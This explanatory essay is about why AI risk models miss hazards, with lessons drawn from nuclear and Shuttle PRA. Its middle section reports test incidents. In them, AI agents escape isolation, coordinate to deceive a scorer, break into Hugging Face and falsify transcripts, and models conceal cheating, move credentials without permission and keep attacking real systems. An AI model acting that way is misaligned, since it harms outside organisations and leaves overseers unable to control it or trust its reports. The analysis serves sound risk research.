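# Adjusting AI risk estimates for hazards and failure pathways the model leaves out

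## Why does leaving hazards out make a risk estimate too low?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with the tools, software and safeguards around it. Developers, governments and outside researchers assess these systems for serious harm they might cause or make easier, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, or an AI system escaping human control. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act now calls on developers to model and estimate systemic risks, and California's SB 53 requires them to assess catastrophic ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rules leave the method largely undefined.

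A few research groups have begun to estimate AI risk numerically. Each estimate covers only the routes to harm that the group thought of and decided to model. Leaving a route out counts its risk as zero, which is rarely correct, so the total is usually too low. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight have worked on this problem for decades, and many of the corrections worth considering for AI come from those fields, or from toxicology and software testing.

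A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a dangerous capability or an unsafe tendency of the system. It causes harm only through a pathway, which is a sequence of events leading from the hazard to the harm. For example, an AI system might be able to write working attack code. A criminal gang gets past its safeguards, uses the code to enter a hospital's network and encrypts the patient records, and treatment stops. The ability to write attack code is the hazard, and the sequence of events that ends with treatment stopping is the pathway. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows a safety standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk model is an explicit set of pathways with probabilities and severities, from which analysts calculate the total risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in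 Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both building detailed scenarios and estimating their risk.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the engineering practice of listing accident pathways, giving each a probability and combining them. It mainly uses two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as a melted reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of component failures and human errors that could cause it. Its branches meet at AND gates, where every event feeding in must happen, and OR gates, where any one is enough. An event tree starts with a single initiating event, such as a burst coolant pipe, and works forwards, branching each time a safety system or an operator might succeed or fail. With either diagram, the analyst can calculate only with the branches that somebody has drawn.

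### How analysts build an estimate for frontier AI

The most detailed public example comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method behind them.

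The modellers first choose which attack scenarios to model. They describe each attack by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). Actors range from hobbyist hackers to the most capable nation-states. In the methodology paper's worked example, combining the lists of actors, targets and vectors gives 560 candidate scenarios, far too many to model in detail. The modellers narrow these down by favouring attacks that have been common in the past, dropping combinations that they consider unrealistic or where they expect AI to make little difference, and merging near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remain, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small companies, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by a state.

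The modellers then split each scenario into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful one does. They break the probability of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour with 14 broad tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving sideways through a network. They assume that an attacker must succeed at every tactic in the scenario, so the probability of the whole attack is the product of the step probabilities, each conditional on the step before.

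The modellers first use incident data and case studies to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Then they ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the modellers approached did this for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For each factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert made 50 sets of judgements, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the estimates across all nine scenarios, the modellers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert reviewed the results.

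Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the resulting loss, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible annual losses in dollars. With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated losses were higher than the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They aimed to demonstrate the method and give others specific numbers to dispute.

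### What one missing pathway does to the total

An invented example shows the effect of an omission more clearly than the cyber models can, because in an invented example the true answer is available. Suppose a developer wants to know the probability that its AI system will contribute to some specified catastrophe within a year. It will deploy the system only if that probability is below 2%. The 2% is its risk threshold, the highest total risk it will accept. Its analysts find three pathways, with probabilities of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% a year. The probability that at least one of them occurs, if they are independent, is

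1 − (0.995 × 0.997 × 0.998) = 0.00997

or about 1%. The system passes with half its allowance to spare.

Now suppose that there is a fourth pathway, which the analysts left out, with a probability of 1.5% a year. Call the modelled risk P_K (the K is for "known"), the unmodelled risk P_U, and the total risk, through any pathway at all, P_T. Then

P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

The last term is subtracted because P_K + P_U double-counts the years in which both a modelled and an unmodelled route would lead to the harm. The true risk, P_T, is 0.00997 + 0.015 − 0.00015, or about 2.5%. The system therefore fails, even if the analysts got all three of their own probabilities exactly right.

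A model's completeness is the share of the total risk that it captures, P_K divided by P_T. Here it is about 40%. Given the threshold, the developer's decision to deploy would have been sound only if the omitted pathways together carried a risk of no more than about 1% a year, meaning that the model captured at least half of the total risk. The developer could not have determined from the model alone whether it did.

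The product term assumes that modelled and unmodelled routes occur independently. If they tend to occur together, the total is lower, though never below the larger of the two probabilities. If they never occur together, the total is the sum of the two. In the example, P_T must therefore lie between 1.5% and 2.5%, and with enough overlap the system would pass after all. But P_T cannot fall below P_K however much the routes overlap, because giving an event one more way to happen cannot make it less likely. This is why we should expect incomplete estimates to be low.

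SaferAI represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by arrows, with probabilities attached. An OR gate in such a network can include a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome occurs through some cause missing from the diagram. This is the standard way for modellers to include P_U. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term matters and don't claim to have found every path, but they set the term to zero for simplicity, which is the same as setting P_U to zero.

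### Why wider error bars do not repair this

Error bars on a risk estimate, even honest ones, don't cover what the model leaves out. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission helps to show why. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that come from limits of knowledge.

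Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, such as how often a given pump fails. Model uncertainty is doubt about how to represent something when specialists have not settled on one approach, such as how the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps behave once cooling is lost. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about contributors to risk that the model leaves out. The cyber models have all three. Their parameter uncertainty includes how likely a ransomware gang is to get into a company's network with a certain AI system's help. Their model uncertainty includes whether an attack really needs every one of its listed tactics to succeed, and their completeness uncertainty includes how much the other 551 combinations would add to the risk estimate.

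Error bars in a risk estimate normally express parameter uncertainty. Suppose the analysts in the invented example decide that each of their three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all three are at the top of their ranges, the total is 1.99%, which is still under the threshold and well short of the true 2.5%. Their best estimate is still 1%. The analysts could widen the bars to reach 2.5%, but to choose that width they would need to have the missing pathway in mind. The bars would then represent a guess at P_U rather than uncertainty about the three modelled pathways.

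Better data on the analysts' three pathways can make matters worse, because it narrows the range around 1% and makes everyone more confident in a figure that is less than half the true risk. SaferAI's intervals have the same limitation. Murray and colleagues write that the intervals reflect an expert's uncertainty "within the bounds of the model".

### Four ways to leave something out

Omissions differ in what analysts knew when they made them, and in which part of the formula they distort.

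Some hazards are missing because nobody thought of them. These are the hardest to deal with, because an analyst cannot calculate their probability. Drouin and colleagues say that unknown failure modes "cannot be addressed analytically", and leave them to measures outside the calculation, such as layered defences and monitoring. A nuclear plant has some protection against surprise, since its designers know its components and what each one is for. Jackson and colleagues argue that this condition fails for frontier AI. A general-purpose system works in open-ended settings, and its possible failures are hard to list in advance. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems, so some hazards may be unknown to an assessor only because nobody looked for them.

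Analysts also leave out hazards they know about. A nuclear plant may have no risk model for earthquakes or for accidents during shutdown, and its analysts may skip fires started by earthquakes because they lack the resources or expect the contribution to be negligible. The cyber models measure only economic damage, although attacks on infrastructure can kill people. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection was also biased towards attacks with a history and against newer combinations suggested by the experts SaferAI consulted, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with self-spreading AI worms. They defend this on the ground that novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That judgement would be reasonable for a mature technology but is less secure here, because a rule that excludes "unrealistic" attacks is based on experience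 of what attackers could do without AI, and the purpose of the exercise is to find out what AI changes. The modellers partly guarded against this by pairing small and large targets to see whether AI lets the same attackers attack larger targets.

Analysts can work on a known exclusion, unlike an unknown one. Under the nuclear guidance, an operator may extend the model to cover the missing item or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that it is too small to matter.

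Analysts can also underestimate the hazards they include, which makes P_K itself too low even when every pathway is present. If the 0.5% pathway in the invented example really had a probability of 1.7%, the total would be about 2.2% and the system would fail. This might happen in the cyber models. On the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues therefore think the results from simulated experts may be systematically too low. The test scores used in the models could also be too low, if testers fail to draw out everything an AI system can do or if the system deliberately performs below its ability. That would lower the estimates for every scenario at once.

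Interactions are the easiest omission to overlook because each part of the model can look right when examined alone. A capability that seems harmless by itself may open a new pathway when combined with another, and that pathway belongs in P_U. Ignoring interactions can also distort the modelled part of the estimate. Murray and colleagues note that they do not measure the link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, though one would expect easier attacks to draw more attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is equally likely to leave an attack hard, with 10 attempts a year at a 1% success rate, or to make it easy, with 30 attempts at 3%. The expected number of successes is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.5 a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts (20) by the average success rate (2%) gives only 0.4, which is a fifth too low even though both averages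 are correct.

Leaving out interactions between factors can make a risk estimate too high as well as too low, as Jackson and colleagues note. For example, attackers and defenders both improve over time, so a model that holds their abilities fixed could be wrong in either direction.

### When an incomplete estimate is too high

The inequality between P_K and P_T holds for true probabilities, but analysts have only an estimate of P_K, which can exceed the true total if it is inflated enough. Suppose the three pathways in the example have a true combined risk of 0.3% a year, the analysts reached 1% by assuming the worst at every step, and the omitted pathways add 0.4%. The true total is then about 0.7%, which is below the analysts' 1%. An incomplete estimate is too high whenever it overstates the modelled risk by more than the omitted pathways would add.

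Engineers call a risk estimate conservative if it errs towards too much risk, and non-conservative if it errs towards too little. In a fault tree, pathways feed into an OR gate, so leaving one out makes the total too low. The steps within a pathway feed into an AND gate, so leaving one out makes the estimate for that pathway too high. For example, suppose an attacker must also get past a security team that stops 60% of intrusions. If the analysts forget the security team, they effectively assume that the attacker always gets past it, and their estimate for the pathway is two and a half times too high. Forgetting practical obstacles has the same effect, such as when a gang cannot launder its ransom money or code that works in a test breaks on a real network.

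SaferAI's risk models contain at least one pessimistic assumption of this kind. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have defeated the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. This assumption overstates the risk from a closed and well-guarded system, but it may be about right for an openly released one.

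Pessimism in one part of a risk estimate can't be relied on to offset gaps in another, because the two errors have unrelated causes and nothing makes them equal in size. Drouin and colleagues warn that a conservative model, which deliberately overestimates risk, may mask other contributors that matter to the decision. If one exaggerated pathway dominates the total, a real pathway looks too small to address.

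### Lower bounds

Nobody has measured whether today's AI risk models are on balance too high or too low. The best evidence is expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues wrote up a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and reported the view that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the risk. They reason that the space of possible scenarios is vast, so any team has to select a few, and if those hold only a fraction of the total risk, the estimate will be systematically low. The field also has no objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has good catalogues of attacks, and it is harder to achieve for loss of control, which has no past cases to build on.

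This is a cautious judgement from one workshop. Three of its authors also worked on the SaferAI cyber models, which arguably makes the judgement more credible, since they are describing a weakness in their own work. It also fits the earlier methodology paper, where Murray and colleagues wrote that decision-makers would ideally have a single figure for total risk to compare with their limits. But credible estimates required so much detail per scenario that the team had to cover fewer scenarios.

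How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for finding the dominant pathways and comparing safeguards. They are much less suited to deciding whether a system is safe enough, which requires an upper bound or a worst case. If a lower bound already exceeds the threshold, the system fails regardless of what the model leaves out. In the invented example, the developer's lower bound is 1% and the limit is 2%, so the risk is at least 1%, but the system may or may not pass.

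## What have assessments of frontier AI missed so far?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into outside companies' computer systems during tests of how well the models could attack computers. Both developers had believed the test environments were cut off from the internet. The intrusions offer a rare chance to compare an assessment with events. When a pathway turns out to be real, the developer may have left it out of the earlier assessment, listed it but dismissed it, or listed it but underestimated it.

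### What OpenAI had published about GPT-5.6

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, the tests it went through and the safeguards around it. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June and the full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, two days before the worst of the break-in began. The cards cover three models, of which Sol is the most capable.

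OpenAI rated all three models "High" for cybersecurity, but not "Critical", the highest level in its framework. A Critical model could, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened (well-defended) target given only a broad goal. OpenAI wrote in both versions of the card that Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing.

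In its most open-ended test, OpenAI had its model Sol search widely used, well-defended software for flaws over several days. Sol found promising flaws and built parts of attacks, but never a complete one. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting new flaws in current products. Sol solved 19 of them, but none of the nine hardest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Sol attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

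OpenAI also described its threat model for cyberattacks, in effect a list of pathways without probabilities. It prioritized three: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. For each, OpenAI considered what now holds back attackers such as mid-tier nation states, cyberterrorists and criminal groups, and designed its safeguards to stop the models from removing those obstacles.

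A separate chapter of the card covers misaligned behaviour, such as actions that go beyond what the user intended. OpenAI had Sol continue internal coding sessions in a simulated environment and used an automated monitor to grade the severity of the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or getting around security controls. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI stressed that the absolute rates were low. In one real session, when a job could not read its files, Sol searched for stored login credentials and moved them to another machine without permission. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had seen these only in artificial tests of the monitor.

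The card described a growing ability to attack computers and a growing tendency to exceed instructions. But OpenAI framed its three priority pathways around human attackers, and none of them starts with an AI system that attacks somebody because doing so would help it finish a task.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of nearly 900 known software flaws. For each one, an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using tools) has to build an attack that exploits the flaw, then retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In July OpenAI ran the benchmark on Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on isolated environments to contain the models.

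According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

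OpenAI brought in investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

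The trouble usually started with agents whose task was impossible because the flaw they were meant to attack could not be exploited. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents then organised large projects to deceive the scorer, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its account, OpenAI puts more weight on a search for the solutions themselves.

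In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) listed five things she had wrong when she joined the investigation. She had assumed that the agents wanted the answers, and that either a few had escaped separately or one had spawned several others. She had not expected how much the agents communicated, their willingness to risk their own tasks for the group, or their efforts to alter records of their actions. She had pictured a much smaller event even though she already knew from OpenAI's first announcement that a break-in had happened, which is more than someone listing failure pathways in advance would have known.

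The investigators concentrated on one week and used AI tools, which they call often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. These limits affect the exact counts and the account of the agents' motives more than the basic facts, because OpenAI's own report confirms both the break-in and the unauthorised communication.

### Why the assessment missed it

OpenAI's published cyber threat model left out the pathway, but OpenAI had listed some of the pathway's steps elsewhere. The card covered the tendency to get around restrictions. The test environment's controls were partly meant to prevent unauthorised network activity, so OpenAI's engineers had also considered the first step. OpenAI underestimated both, and its threat model did not connect the steps into a route to harm.

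Three of OpenAI's assumptions failed. It treated blocking direct internet access as enough, although agents could still reach internal services that they shared. It expected agents with separate tasks to stay separate, so assessing what one agent could do seemed to cover what a thousand could do. It also built its cyber threat model around attacks that people direct. In its report, OpenAI advises other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, and adds that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that are hard to see when each weakness is assessed separately.

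All of this could have been imagined beforehand, because parts of it had already happened. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get around its network restrictions after being given an impossible task. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The full system card came out two days later with the sentence about hardened targets unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some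 of them could have triggered an earlier response, and reports that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

OpenAI's own findings suggest that the conditions behind the incident are less rare than the company says. It calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, so any large run would give many persistent agents a task that was probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the model's unauthorised probing of its surroundings increased during training. Some of this probing earned the model a reward.

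It is harder to settle whether the sentence about hardened targets was false. OpenAI's report says the incident showed agents successfully attacking "hardened production environments". But the research model, which was not one of the three models in the card, carried out most of the attack, although agents running on GPT-5.6 took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a later card for a new release of Sol, keeps the cybersecurity rating at High. The sentence may have been accurate about Sol under the test conditions. It was still a poor guide to what OpenAI's systems could do that week, because the card assessed models for release and the main danger came from a model OpenAI had not released.

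### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, grouped into three incidents, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

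All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, which also tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped after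 concluding that the target was real.

In this case, the assumption that a test with only fictional targets could not hurt anyone was wrong. Anthropic writes that such a test may appear to be low-risk, and that the company needs to change how it models these threats. By its own account, then, it had in effect dismissed this pathway. In a fault tree, harm required the model to have a connection to real systems AND to attack what it found there. The second condition was close to certain, since attacking was the task. The risk therefore depended almost entirely on the first, which Anthropic had effectively given a probability of zero without checking every connection.

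Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers want). It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and attributes most of the behaviour to the false information in the prompt. This describes the third incident fairly but fits the first less well, because in all four runs Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real and continued anyway. The harm in that incident required both a misconfigured network and a model that would carry on. Assessors who cover operational errors and model behaviour in separate chapters could rate each as minor and never consider the two together.

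### What outside reviewers had noticed

OpenAI's full card includes findings from several outside testers, and some closely resemble what happened days later. AISI found that Sol often played down or concealed cheating in its summaries for users, even though it described the same strategies as cheating in its own reasoning. Sol sometimes appeared to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it anticipated. OpenAI reported that Sol's reasoning about how it would be graded was most common in certain tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks. In July, agents given impossible tasks spent days trying to get past a check they expected from the scorer.

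In a separate cyber assessment, AISI judged Sol capable of attacking at least small corporate networks with weak defences, provided that Sol already had access and somebody had directed it to attack. Had AISI or OpenAI considered this finding together with Sol's tendency to cheat, they might have asked what would happen if that tendency led Sol to attack without being directed to.

Other outside findings were more reassuring. Irregular reported that Sol still had limitations against hardened targets and in coordinating the parts of an operation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. Neither finding gave readers any reason to expect the July incident, although the incident does not refute them, since a different model carried out most of it.

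Readers of the card could also see the tendency, though not the pathway. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took the card as evidence that Sol was too willing to override restrictions set by its users. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what motivated the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

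### Why the incidents do not measure the unmodelled risk

The developer in the invented example needs to know whether the risk from its omitted pathways is above or below about 1% a year. The July incidents show that omitted pathways exist, so P_U is above zero, but they do not show whether it is above 1%. None of them was the kind of catastrophe that developer is worried about. OpenAI also had not published a probability that its agents would break out of a test. If it had put the chance at one in a thousand per year, the break-in would be strong evidence against that estimate. But a rating of "High", or a statement that absolute rates are low, is compatible with almost any outcome.

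Incident counts do not supply the missing number either. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from the same faulty scenario. AISI found unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI's rate is higher partly because Anthropic counted only cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Both rates also depend on how hard people looked. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents within two days of starting its review, after the first had gone unnoticed since April.

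The records investigators rely on may also be incomplete. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but the 7% figure is a reason for caution about any rate based on reading transcripts.

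OpenAI's card does contain some numerical forecasts. To predict how often Sol would produce disallowed content, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted the violations. It estimated, for instance, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its policy on harassment. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the result with GPT-5.5's real record. The median error was small, a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method.

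These forecasts cover behaviour in ordinary use, in categories that OpenAI had named in advance. OpenAI also searched its simulated ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. The behaviour that mattered in July appeared in training runs and tests, where agents had impossible tasks, far more time and no production safeguards. A forecast can be accurate to within a factor of 1.5 for the situations it samples but contain no information about other situations.

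### When missing obstacles make the risk look too high

Some evidence suggests that assessments can also overestimate risk by leaving out safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, with and without the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. With them, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. An estimate of the risk to the public that used the July test conditions would therefore be much too high. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after it knew what to look for, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Obstacles outside a developer's control can also limit harm. For example, the software registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package.

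In one of the two main pathways in OpenAI's biological threat model, an AI model helps novices make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. Models do very well on written tests of the relevant knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, found that Sol or a version with fewer restrictions achieved the highest scores to date on several expert-level benchmarks. But a novice also needs practical laboratory skill, which written tests do not measure, so higher scores do not by themselves show that a novice is more likely to succeed.

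Hong and colleagues tested the practical step in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. An estimate that assumed a large benefit from the models' knowledge would have been too high for these novices and models.

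The trial cannot show that AI gave no help. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages mean that four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates then runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. An assumption that mid-2025 models made a novice ten times as likely to succeed would fall well outside that range, but an assumption that they made success twice as likely would fall within it. The models of 2026 are also more capable than those in the trial.

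## How far wrong were risk estimates in spaceflight and nuclear power?

Few people have published probabilities of harm from frontier AI, and the accident record is short, so nobody can yet say how wrong such estimates tend to be. Spaceflight and nuclear power have longer records, which include disasters whose probability engineers had estimated beforehand. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2015), Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used these records to ask how much larger a new system's total risk is than the part its analysts know and understand.

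Benjamin and colleagues divided total risk by known risk and found ratios from about one to about ten. This ratio is close to P_T divided by P_K, except that the excess over known risk includes pathways the analysts had listed but underestimated, as well as pathways they had left out. The system in the invented example passes only if this ratio is below two.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Shuttle from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets and ruptured the fuel tank. In 2003 a piece of foam insulation fell from Columbia's tank and punctured the wing, and the spacecraft broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. Benjamin and colleagues collected the estimates that analysts had made over the years:

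| Year | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach, with more use of data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | PRA of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar PRA, without integrating the vehicle's parts | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRA, after both accidents | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

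Estimates made in hindsight are much higher for the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme, starting with the first flight. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, cites her results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays slightly different figures from a newspaper, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

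Compared with a risk of about 1 in 10, the 1982 estimate was 100 to 1,000 times too low and the 1983 estimate was three or four times too low. The 1995 and 1998 estimates were lower than the risk Hamlin calculated for the end of the programme, after NASA had made all its improvements.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain how some of these errors arose. Before Challenger, NASA required analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without a formal analysis. In 1995 the analysts had more freedom but limited resources, so they left out components they assumed were unimportant. They also left out some external causes, such as micrometeoroids (tiny, fast-moving particles in space) penetrating anything except the heat-shield tiles. *2009 Space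 Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) lists strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the largest single source of risk, at 1 in 277 per flight, or nearly a third of the total. The 1995 model may have captured some of this risk through the tiles, but it left out part of what was later found to be the largest hazard.

Published accounts of these estimates differ slightly. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in an earlier version of their paper, date the 1-in-131 estimate to 1985 and give one end of the last range as 1 in 161 instead of 1 in 61. The later version is probably right on both points. Paté-Cornell and Dillon also describe a broad study from 1995, with results between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. The full model's results included 1 in 67, which lies outside the earlier version's range. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle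 Is Still a Risky Ride* reports another figure from the mid-1990s, 1 in 248, from a NASA contractor. These differences are small compared with the gap between any of the figures and Hamlin's reconstruction of the early risk.

### What the factor of five measures

Nobody carried out a detailed PRA of the Shuttle just before Challenger, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated what one would have found. They took Hamlin's retrospective model and replaced its risks of launch debris and catastrophic booster failure with the much lower values that analysts assigned at the end of the programme, about 1 in 940 for debris and 1 in 1,500 for the boosters. This was meant to show what analysts would have believed if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had not happened. The change lowers the total risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. Before the 25th flight, the full retrospective risk was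 about five times the edited one, which corresponds to a completeness of about 20%.

The factor of five is therefore a construction by Benjamin and colleagues, not one of Hamlin's findings. They assumed that analysts in 1986 would have been badly wrong about two hazards and right about all the others. Analysts would probably have made other mistakes too, since those of 1995 left out part of the risk from micrometeoroids. But analysts who took the early warnings seriously would have given the two hazards higher values than Benjamin and colleagues did.

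There were plenty of warnings before both Shuttle accidents. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger. Engineers also knew that foam insulation from the tank could damage the spacecraft. In the early 1990s, a study of the heat-shield tiles attributed about 10% of the Shuttle's total risk to them and identified debris from the tank's insulation as one cause of damage. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, which made the connection easier to miss. In the Columbia accident, the foam struck the front edge of the wing, which has panels made of a different material from the tiles.

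Benjamin and colleagues therefore class both accidents as underestimated risks, not unknown ones. They think ground tests and uncrewed flights had removed most of the unknowns before the first crewed launch. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a statistical analysis by Kaplan showing that a much higher probability of failure could already have been inferred from the near misses before Challenger. The 1983 estimate was also not far off. It therefore seems too generous to say, as the Shuttle's program manager told the newspaper, that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time.

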